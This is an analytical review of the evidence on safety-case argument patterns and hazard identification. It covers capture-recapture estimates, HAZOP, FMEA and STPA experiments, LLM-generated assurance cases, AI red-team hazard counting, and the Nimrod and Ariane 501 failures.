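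Hawkins and Kelly had designed the patterns, and the team chose the criteria for judging them. Nobody wrote an argument without patterns for either system as a comparison, so the claim that the aircraft developers "may well" have found the gaps only later is a guess, though a reasonable one. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the patterns are fairly easy to understand, but also report that newcomers had difficulties and needed better instructions.

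The aircraft developers noticed that much of their effort went into general assurance work that did not address any specific software contribution to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues welcome the sharper focus on these contributions. It is surely an improvement for listed hazards, but general work may turn up a problem nobody has listed, and a team that cuts this work to suit the pattern could miss it.

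### Other trials, and the missing experiment

Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz, who compiled the NOR-STA catalogue, tried something closer to a before-and-after comparison. They started with an example argument from Kansas State University for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. The argument had about 750 elements and no explicit patterns. One researcher chose places where patterns would fit, the other reviewed the choices, and they then restructured the argument.

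One pattern required definitions of the pump's intended use and environment, which the original example had not stated explicitly. These definitions affect the hazard list, because a pump that is safe on a hospital ward may be dangerous in a home where no nurse is watching. But the example was generic, with some parts deliberately undeveloped, so it was easier to improve than a finished safety case would have been.

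Yamamoto and Matsuno (2013) identified areas where Japanese software engineers tended to go wrong while teaching them. In *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case*, they proposed patterns to help the engineers avoid these mistakes and evaluated the patterns on a system for managing devices on a local network. In *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow*, Yamamoto (2014) did the same for a smart card system, with patterns based on diagrams of how data moves through it.

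Applying a pattern to one system can show that the pattern is usable there. To learn whether patterns help people find hazards, researchers would have to give two groups the same system, let only one group use patterns, and have independent judges count the hazards each group missed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases* why such evidence is scarce. Few safety cases are public, companies can't share their data, and such long studies get little funding. Managers are also unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice.

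### Notation and the search for doubts

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tested whether the notation people use influences the structure of their safety argument. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) later cited that experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. This claim is about GSN in general, but a pattern could plausibly make the bias worse, since it supplies the steps of the argument as well as its conclusion.

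The 2019 paper also reports that the software company BlackBerry QNX prepared six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company instead asked engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, and then tried to eliminate each of their arguments. This uncovered more than twenty problems that the company had previously missed.

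For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they put new code up for review. They had always said yes when asked whether they followed this process. When the company asked if they could think of a time when someone had not followed it, some recalled that colleagues didn't always republish the results after revising the code. They had worried about this for some time but thought it too minor to report.

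Hobbs was describing his own company's success, and any fresh review might have found some of the same problems. He concedes that ordinary audits could have found his examples, but they hadn't. Changing the question seems to have mattered, and a pattern could include the same question in every branch. This would work best for hazards that people know about but the log omits. The programmers already knew about the skipped checks, and asking people for their doubts can't reveal a hazard that nobody suspects.

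### How much engineers use patterns

Research on argument patterns is plentiful. Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, found 92 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2003 and October 2023. The average rose from four studies a year in 2009–2013 to eight a year in 2014–2018. Machine learning and ethics are newer topics. York had the most authors, with 65, and the next institution had 22.

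These figures measure research activity. The review selected papers that described ways to represent, create or use patterns, and it did not assess whether the patterns had made any system safer. The review refers to the "wide use" of patterns, as do Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz, but Habli and colleagues write that "very little reuse of patterns has been reported", particularly between organisations, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. Both claims could be right if companies reuse patterns privately. But Hawkins, one of Habli's colleagues, co-designed one of the main catalogues and would have had good reason to mention any successes he knew of.

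The published patterns also cover some subjects much better than others. Luo, Li and van den Brand, in *A Categorization of GSN-based Safety Cases and Patterns* (2016), sorted 73 patterns from eight publications. They classed 42 as arguments about the product and 21 as arguments about the development process. Only two were separate arguments for confidence in the evidence, and none were for confidence in contextual information, such as a list of hazards. Luo and colleagues suggest that the safety arguments already cover this implicitly, which is true of Weaver's pattern but not of Kelly's ALARP pattern.

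For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 practitioners and interviewed the nine who agreed, including developers, safety analysts and staff of a US certifying agency. The paper reports only one of them, a safety specialist with 25 years' experience, as saying that patterns had helped him a lot. Four wanted the field to share more knowledge through real examples, standards, patterns and guidelines.

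Most of the interviewees' comments concerned safety cases in general. Some found the method too flexible, because a manufacturer might overlook or omit certain aspects of safety. This supports using patterns, since a missing standard branch is easier to notice. Two of the most experienced users valued assurance cases for new systems that no regulation yet covers, but these systems are also the least likely to have a suitable pattern. Cheng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and safety conferences, so people who disliked safety cases may have been less likely to take part.

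The evidence about safety cases as a whole is not much firmer. Habli and colleagues found that the research consisted largely of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of big projects that were "little more than detailed anecdotes". They want researchers to explain how a safety case should change what engineers do, and then test that explanation against rival ones. In one example, they suggest that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for an aircraft's wheel-braking software but would reduce incidents for an unmanned aircraft that taxis itself. If this is right, careful argument matters most where the system is new. Nobody has yet run the study they outline, which would need five years of operating data.

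### Language models that fill in patterns

Filling in a pattern is slow, and researchers have begun using language models to do it. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They rewrote published patterns as formal rules and asked the models to produce assurance cases for four systems. In some tests they added general instructions, facts about the system such as how it operates and its test results, or a worked example from a fifth system. They compared each output with a case that human experts had written.

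One of their scores measures similarity of meaning, with 1 for identical texts. The table gives GPT-4o's median over five runs.

| System | No pattern or other help | Pattern, instructions and example | The same, plus facts about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Underwater robot | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Infusion pump | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Instant messaging server | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

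For the drone system, GPT-4o scored almost as well without any facts about the system as with them. Much of that pattern is fixed wording, including the assumption "All relevant threats have been identified". A model can raise its score by copying that sentence without identifying any threats. The human version was also partly mechanical. Only its lower part had been published, so Odu and colleagues completed the rest by replacing "System" with the system's name, ACAS Xu. They acknowledge that the published cases may have been in the models' training data.

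The underwater robot example shows a different weakness, which is that an argument can look finished when branches are missing. The experts' case had 24 elements, while GPT-4o produced 42 and GPT-4 Turbo 18 from the same material. The pattern allowed any number of copies of certain branches, and for one goal GPT-4 Turbo wrote one copy where the experts had written three.

Two of the researchers also rated 40 of the generated cases from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05. The raters could give credit for sensible elements that the experts had not thought of, such as a missed hazard, but the study doesn't count these elements. Odu and colleagues recommend that models write first drafts and experts correct them. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. Better scores would still show only that a model can reproduce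 the experts' argument, including its omissions.

Automation could improve safety arguments or leave them with less substance. Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2018), hypothesize that it saves effort and reduces the risk of ill-formed or inadequate arguments. This is plausible for structural errors, which software can check. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that a safety case written only as paperwork is likely to become "shelf-ware", written after the fact and prone to confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote them.

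The Wildcat study supports that worry. The team got stuck on a blank, which led them to discover that they had not defined the software's contribution. A language model would probably have filled the blank with a plausible sentence, and a reviewer would have had less reason to stop there. So automation probably makes thoughtless filling-in more likely, at least where the aim is to produce a document. Developers could reduce the risk by having the model leave a blank wherever it lacks evidence, or list doubts for engineers to investigate.

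### Which kinds of capture people have tested

These studies mainly address two of the four meanings of "capture". The case studies and language model tests show that patterns can hold arguments about quite different systems, including a novel prototype. This suggests that patterns would have a place for a new hazard once somebody had found it. The evidence that patterns prompt people to search for hazards is weaker. Patterns exposed missing analysis in the aircraft study and missing definitions in the pump argument, but no trial measured whether people found more hazards with patterns than without them.

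The aircraft's Safety Monitor limited harm and could block a dangerous output whatever had gone wrong in the Controller. But the developers had included it before anyone applied the patterns, and its safety properties came from hazards they already knew about.

No trial followed a safety argument into service to see whether engineers would withdraw the conclusion when a new hazard appeared. In the nearest case, BlackBerry QNX could not immediately fix some newly found problems, so it sent the certification body thirteen requests for a concession, each with a plan to fix the problem. That may have been a sensible response to minor faults in procedure, but it is weak evidence of what a company would do if the new problem were serious enough to take the product off the market.

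## Experiments that measure how many hazards analysts miss

Researchers have measured how many hazards analysts miss when they compile a hazard list, but nobody has tested whether argument patterns help engineers find more hazards. The measurements matter for both patterns and bespoke arguments.

Nobody knows how many hazards a real system has, so researchers compare an analyst's list with a second team's list, with all participants' combined list, or with later accidents. These comparisons usually overestimate the share of hazards that analysts find, because they leave out hazards that everyone missed.

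### Four ways to search

Analysts usually follow a method that tells them where to look. The experiments mostly concern four of these.

| Method | What the analysts work through | A question about the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Attributes of the design, each combined with guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE and LATE | Water level, LESS: what if the water doesn't cover the heating element? |
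| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each part or step, and the ways it could fail | What if the cut-off switch sticks? |
| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | Each step of a task, with prompts for a group discussion | What if someone fills the kettle while it is plugged in? |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A diagram of which people and components control which others | When would it be dangerous to switch the element on? |

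HAZOP began in chemical plants, where a team might combine "pressure" with MORE and discuss what would happen if the pressure in a pipe rose too high. FMEA is better at finding single failures than dangerous combinations. SWIFT is quicker and less structured than either. STPA is the newest of the four, and its users also look for accidents in which no part fails. All four methods require a description of how the system is supposed to work.

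### Two contractors, one requirement

Britain's Ministry of Defence sometimes pays two companies to develop rival proposals for the same equipment. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the two contractors' hazard logs from one such competition. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard. They used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, and spent almost the same time on three related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). An independent safety auditor matched the entries in the two logs halfway through the competition. A different auditor repeated the matching at the end, without seeing the first auditor's results.

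To estimate how many hazards both contractors had missed, Caseley and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method from biology. Biologists catch some animals, tag them and release them. If half the animals in a second catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about half the population.

For hazards, let N be the unknown total. The first team found N₁ hazards, a share of N₁/N. If the second team's N₂ hazards are a fair sample of the total, the first team should have found the same share of those. With N₁₂ for the number that both teams found, this means that N₁₂/N₂ = N₁/N, and therefore

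N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

Halfway through, the contractors had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common. The estimated total was 46 × 40 / 22, or about 84. They had found 64 different hazards between them, so about 20 were missing. At the end, they had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total was then 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47, and they had found 46.

| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found by either | Estimated total |
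|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Midpoint, without later-abandoned enhancements | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

Caseley and colleagues think the searches had probably matured by the end, when each contractor had found about 85% of the estimated total. They suggest this may be a reasonable result for an early stage of a project.

Better searching can't be the whole explanation, though. Not counting the abandoned enhancements, the contractors had listed 56 different hazards at the midpoint, more than the total estimated at the end. Some entries must have disappeared in between. The contractors may have merged them or designed the hazards out, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard.

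Matching entries required judgement. One contractor listed "human error", while the other had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. One wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level", which could also cover noise that reveals a position to the enemy. Other entries had no match. One contractor missed excessive vibration and the other missed inadequate ventilation, both ordinary hazards.

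The contractors also disagreed about the severity of some of the shared hazards, giving the same rating to 23 of the 35. For two hazards, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a good reason, such as one design using more toxic materials, but the auditors looked for the reasons only because they had a second list to compare.

### When two teams think alike

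Capture-recapture assumes that the two searches are independent. A hazard on the first team's list must be no more likely than any other hazard to appear on the second team's list. This is rarely quite true, since some hazards are easier to find than others and both teams tend to find the easy ones. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. (The error can also go the other way. If one team concentrates on mechanical parts and the other on software, they will share few hazards and the estimate will be too high.)

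Caseley and colleagues give the example of a team that finds 30 hazards and a second team that finds 20, all of them on the first team's list. The formula gives a total of 30. The same numbers could arise because the first team found everything or because the second team searched hastily and found only the obvious hazards.

Their own comparison has this weakness. They say that the common requirement, the single standard and the similar staff add to confidence in the results. These similarities make the comparison fairer, but they also make it more likely that both contractors overlooked the same hazards. The final estimate of 47 is therefore better read as a rough minimum. Capture-recapture also can't count hazards that neither team could have found because nobody in the field had yet described them.

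An invented example shows how this could mislead an AI developer. Two red teams (people who attack a model to find out what harm it can do) test the same model separately. One finds 30 hazards and the other 25, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 25 / 15 = 50 hazards. Together the teams have found 40, so the developer knows there are more to look for.

Now suppose both teams work from the same checklist. They still find 30 and 25 hazards, but 22 of them appear on both lists. The estimated total falls to 30 × 25 / 22, or about 34, of which they have found 33. The combined list looks nearly complete, although the model is no safer and the teams have found seven fewer hazards than before.

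The example is only arithmetic, and real red teams might behave differently. A good checklist might help both teams find more hazards. If they found 38 and 35 with 27 in common, they would have 46 between them instead of 40. But the example suggests a danger in shared argument patterns. If every developer uses a pattern with the same hazard headings, their lists will resemble each other, and a regulator could easily mistake the resemblance for evidence that the lists are complete.

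### Two workshops in one clinic

The contractors used much the same methods, but Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two different ones at a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They ran two workshops on the same day with different participants, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The first group spent two hours on SWIFT, and the second spent six hours, including lunch, on a version of FMEA for healthcare. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

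Even counting partial matches, the FMEA group found only 28 of the SWIFT group's 61 risks, and the SWIFT group found only 30 of the FMEA group's 72. The FMEA group selected for further analysis 12 risks that it had given its highest rating, including the risk that staff might record the wrong dose. The SWIFT group had no full match for any of the 12.

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that there were 190 risks in total. By the same count, the two groups had found about 110.

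Only one group used each method, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the people. The SWIFT group also had far less time. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and found few risks in common, so the people evidently matter a good deal.

Both groups also missed problems the service already knew about. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. The diagram covered only tasks under the service's control, but the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics took blood samples.

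The FMEA group discussed how well patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had treated as a central safety issue. They set the topic aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and the results included only a narrower entry about explaining a new dose. The fixed structure led people to drop a hazard that somebody had already raised. Potts and colleagues propose recording issues that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. An argument pattern could easily include a place for such issues, and one would probably be more useful than another copy of {Hazard X}.

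### Checking the list against accidents

Accident reports can reveal hazards that two teams of analysts both missed. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985) used accident reports in one of its three tests. Reliability was the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that a particular analyst or team found. Coverage compared a method's results with those of other methods, counting only the kinds of hazard the method was meant to find. Validity was the share of hazards in accident reports that the analysts had identified.

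According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP scored 89% for coverage and 71% for validity, which means analysts had missed almost three in ten of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. Suokas thought the search procedures were a main cause of the omissions because they work more like rules of thumb than like an algorithm, so an analyst can follow every step correctly and still miss a hazard.

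Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. For each contributing factor, they judged whether analysts would have identified it by applying one of four methods, which included HAZOP and FMEA. They judged that analysts would have identified 55% of the factors overall, including 66% of physical factors, 49% of human factors, and only 33% of factors related to management and information.

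These figures are judgements about analyses that nobody carried out. People who know how an accident happened tend to think it was foreseeable, so the real figures could well be lower. The differences between the categories may be more useful. Many hazards of general-purpose AI models depend on how people use the answers and how companies supervise the system, which are closer to the categories where the methods did worst.

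Analysts can find much of what one method misses by adding another. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) followed a small chemical plant from design to its first operation. Using HAZOP, they identified 35% of the roughly 200 hazards that could have been found from diagrams. They then added an action error analysis, going through the operating procedure and asking what would happen if the operator did each step too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. This brought the total to 99%.

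HAZOP was at a disadvantage here because the team had no operating procedures when they used it. The percentages also assume that the team had found every hazard when they wrote the report, immediately after the plant started up. About 20 more hazards had emerged during the final checks and commissioning, and nobody could have found them from diagrams.

One problem at this late stage was that a single fault in the plant's controller could open a valve and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed a general form of this problem before, but somebody had written it down ambiguously, and a partial fix made it seem less pressing. Because the team had already found the hazard and lost track of it, a better search would not have helped. Taylor and colleagues sensibly concluded that engineers should analyse a system again after solving a safety problem.

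### Do prompts help?

Analysts who use guide words seem to search more thoroughly than those who don't. The best evidence comes from two experiments in *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases* (Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2015). Participants read 33 use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how someone uses a piece of software. They had an hour to list events that could interrupt the normal sequence, such as a missing form or an expired credit card. Half used HAZOP guide words and half worked in any way they liked.

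The first experiment had 18 students. The second had 82 professionals, but the researchers could use the results of only 64. They scored each person against all the valid events anyone found in the steps that person had covered.

| Participants | Completeness, unaided | Completeness, guide words | Steps per minute, unaided | Steps per minute, guide words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.17 | 0.26 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
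| Professionals | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1.77 | 1.04 |

Guide words produced more complete results in both experiments, and the differences were statistically significant. Even in the best group, though, the average person still missed about three quarters of the events that others had found.

The guide words also slowed people down. In an hour, the average student who used them covered about 38 of the 156 steps, while the average unaided student covered about 134. If the events were spread evenly through the document, the unaided students found more than twice as many in total, and the unaided professionals also found more than those who used guide words. So guide words help people who have time to finish, but a team with a week to test a model before its release might find more hazards without them, at least at first.

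These events are not hazards, and the researchers excluded some that a safety engineer would want to keep, including internal system failures and lost connections. Each participant also worked alone, whereas HAZOP is normally a team exercise. The figures of 15% to 26% are therefore weak evidence of what a professional safety team would miss.

The distillation study provides weaker support for prompts. For similar equipment, the team recorded 9 potential disturbances without a printed list of causes and 19 in a later analysis with one. The team had more practice by then, which could explain part of the increase. Taylor and colleagues thought the list was most useful late in a long session, when people were running out of imagination and patience.

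But people can also fill in prompts mechanically. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a conference paper on hazard reviews in the oil and gas industry, describes a persistent "check the box" mentality, even though accident investigators keep finding hazards that the reviews missed.

### Tests of STPA

The experiments don't support the *STPA Handbook*'s claim that including software and human operators ensures that the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". STPA might still seem the most promising method for complicated software. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that more losses now arise from interactions between parts that are all working as intended, and an analyst who considers only broken parts would miss these.

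Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). The researchers counted the software safety requirements that the groups derived. The average score, which they call recall, was 0.44 for STPA, 0.33 for FMEA and 0.23 for fault trees. STPA also took longest, averaging 116 minutes against 94 and 88 for the other two.

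The unrounded scores (0.443, 0.326 and 0.231) add up to exactly 1, which should happen only if no two techniques produced the same requirement or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The scores are therefore safer to read as each technique's share of the output. On that reading, STPA was the most productive method, but its score doesn't mean that the students who used it missed 56% of the requirements, and the experiment doesn't show how many they missed.

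Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two other methods for analysing whole systems. They measured whether the same analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results agreed with a reference analysis. STPA users identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them.

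One of the other two methods was Net-HARMS, which looks for risks in individual tasks and in the links between them. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analyses. This fits the results from the clinic and the distillation unit. Since different people and methods miss different hazards, a safety case should rest on more than one search, preferably by teams that have not seen each other's lists.

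Dallat and colleagues also asked experts to examine the "false alarms", risks that participants had listed but that were missing from the expert analysis. Some of these may have been real. Any experiment that uses an expert list as the answer key will lower a participant's score for finding a hazard that the experts never considered. Such experiments could therefore underrate the people who are best at finding novel hazards.

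### What doesn't carry over to AI models

The figures from these experiments don't apply to AI models. An estimate of 85% for two defence contractors, who had standards and earlier projects to draw on, can't be used to predict what a red team will find in a new model. The methods are also harder to use on AI models. HAZOP needs an intended behaviour to compare deviations with, and FMEA needs parts or steps that can fail. A developer can describe the software around a model in these terms, including the tools the model can use and the points at which a person must approve an action, and some researchers have applied STPA to frontier AI. But there is no comparable list of parts for what a model learned in training.

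*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on red teaming, points out that testers often don't know how to look for failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations, and that failures are often hard to explain afterward. Without an explanation, two red teams may not be able to tell whether they have found the same hazard. If one team reports ten ways to get dangerous instructions out of a model, these could be ten hazards or ten examples of one, and the capture-recapture estimate would depend on how they are counted.

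Capture-recapture also requires the number of hazards to stay the same while the teams search, but it may change if the developer updates the model or its tools in that time.

AI developers have the advantage of being able to observe a model thousands of times. With that much data, they can use a statistical method called Good-Turing estimation, which needs no second team. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If testers run 1,000 sessions and 20 kinds of failure each appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 2%.

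*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a related method for bounding this chance and compares it with simple Good-Turing approaches. The researchers tested it on 5,001 sessions with AI agents. They used scores from a language model to flag 1,033 sessions as possible failures, then sorted these into 538 categories. With an average of only about two sessions per category, many categories were probably rare, and testers could keep finding new ones for a long time.

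This is more informative than stating that the hazard list is complete, and a developer could put it in a safety case as evidence for that branch of the argument. The figure still depends on a judge that recognises failures, and harm that develops over months might not be visible in any single session. It also applies only to use that resembles the test sessions. If testers have only watched an agent write software, their 2% is no longer a good estimate once customers ask the agent to manage their bank accounts.

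## Accident and failure inquiries where the hazard was missed

Experiments show how often analysts overlook hazards, but the experiments end before the system enters service. Accident investigators start from a known harm and work back to what the engineers knew, what they wrote down and who approved it.

People missed the hazard in different ways in three failures: a fire on a Royal Air Force (RAF) aircraft in 2006, the loss of a rocket in 1996 and the swaying of a London footbridge in 2000. Only the aircraft had a safety case, but in all three, someone had reasoned that the design was sound.

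Investigations like these can't show how often safety arguments fail, because they only cover cases where something went wrong. Lions (1996) notes in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the rocket's reviewers had successfully handled thousands of other problems. Investigators also know which hazard mattered, whereas the engineers saw it among many others. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group concedes in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) that weaknesses in a safety case are often easy to identify after a major accident. An inquiry's account of what happened is therefore usually more reliable than its claims about what would have prevented it.

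### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire started in a bay low in the fuselage, where a duct carrying very hot air ran close to fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design changes. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969 so that one engine could supply hot air to start another. In about 1979 it connected an extra air-conditioning unit, which kept the duct hot for much of each flight. In about 1989 it made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature, and refuelling could make a tank overflow through a valve just ahead of the bay. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the aircraft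 and seep in through the joints.

Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow, and next most likely from a leaking pipe coupling. He couldn't be certain, because enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. If the fuel did overflow, every part may have worked as its designers intended. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, emphasizes this point.

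The Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, completed the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, a Ministry project team completed the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

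BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

The fatal hazard was on the list as H73, but the analysts missed the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the duct. Haddon-Cave writes that the safety case "missed the key dangers", which is fair as a description of the analysis, though H73 was not strictly a novel hazard. The Nimrod case belongs to the mildest grade of novelty, in which a known type of hazard arises by a new route. Even the route was new only to the people who wrote the safety case, since crews had already seen fuel escape from the valve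 during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

The authors of the safety case also got several facts about H73 wrong, as *MASSC Issue 3* explains:

- They counted on a fire detection and suppression system, but the bay had neither.
- They wrote that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting.
- They relied on the duct's insulation, which had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
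- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod could have corrected most of these errors. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that none of them had contributed to the safety case and very few knew it existed.

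In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod burst. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call", but the engineers did not withdraw their conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

An argument pattern probably wouldn't have saved the aircraft. A pattern with one branch per hazard would have given H73 its own goal with nothing beneath it, which is harder to overlook than one open entry among many. But the project team eventually filled that gap with a wrong rating. The same people would probably have done no better with a bespoke argument, because they already believed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway".

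Asking the crews how they used the duct, or inspecting the bay, would very likely have exposed the false statements. Haddon-Cave concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. That is plausible but less certain, because someone would still have had to pay for a modification or restrict a heavily used aircraft when the Ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20%.

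### When safety cases become routine

Other safety cases seem to have had problems similar to the Nimrod's. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases tended to follow "the same, repetitive, mechanical format", and that consultants' secretaries had prepared some of them. He found similar criticisms in Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a regulator that has reviewed many safety cases, found that some poor ones had failed to identify major hazards.

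Tim Kelly did more than almost anyone to promote argument patterns, but he also warned about reusing them. His 2008 article, as summarised in the manual *MASSC Issue 3*, lists seven traps, including safety cases that become routine through reuse. In the manual's version of his advice, when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, reviewers should ask whether the writers have forced the issues into a previously accepted structure. The manual adds that it is easy to think only about what is already written down and neglect what nobody has identified. This is good evidence against careless use of patterns, partly because it comes from their co-inventor.

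The manual draws heavily on the Nimrod inquiry, but its worked example still assumes that somebody has identified all credible hazards. The example's claim that flying orders "mitigate hazards" rests on this assumption. The manual does say that the safety case's author would have to justify the assumption elsewhere in the safety case, and it tells readers not to use the example as a template.

### Ariane 501

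The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The European Space Agency (ESA) and its French counterpart appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The rocket had no safety case in the sense used here, but its engineers relied on equipment that had worked well on Ariane 4. Lions established the chain of events:

1. Two identical units measured the rocket's position and movement, one active and one as a backup. Both ran practically the same software as on Ariane 4. One routine was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.
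2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a number in this routine grew far larger than before.
3. The software tried to convert the number into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed, and the backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required.
4. A fraction of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
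5. The main computer read the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned sharply, started to break up and destroyed itself.

The engineers had considered this type of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety, which was wrong for one of them. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against flight paths, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

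On earlier Ariane rockets, the routine let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The board presumed that the engineers had kept the routine because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

This is again a known type of hazard arising in a new way, and a clear example of the inappropriate reuse that Kelly and McDermid warned about a year later.

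A pattern might have helped more here than with the Nimrod. Lions recommends that every critical device come with a declaration of its operating limits. A pattern for reused equipment could include a placeholder for these limits and a goal that the new system stays within them. An engineer could hardly have supported that goal without looking up the trajectory. But the partners had chosen to leave the trajectory out, so they might also have filled the placeholder with a general statement about Ariane 4's good record. A bespoke argument seems less likely to have helped, because the engineers had already reasoned about individual variables in this software but lacked the right data.

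A better test would almost certainly have found the problem on Ariane 5. Engineers could have fed simulated flight signals into the unit on the ground, and the board later reproduced the failure by simulation, so this is the most secure of the judgements about what would have changed these outcomes. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations but dropped the idea in 1992. According to Lions, the board accepted the technical reasons for this but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

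The board also conceded that design errors of this type are not easy to detect. Not everyone accepted its account, and the computer scientist Le Lann wrote in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that there was still no widespread agreement on the nature of the failure.

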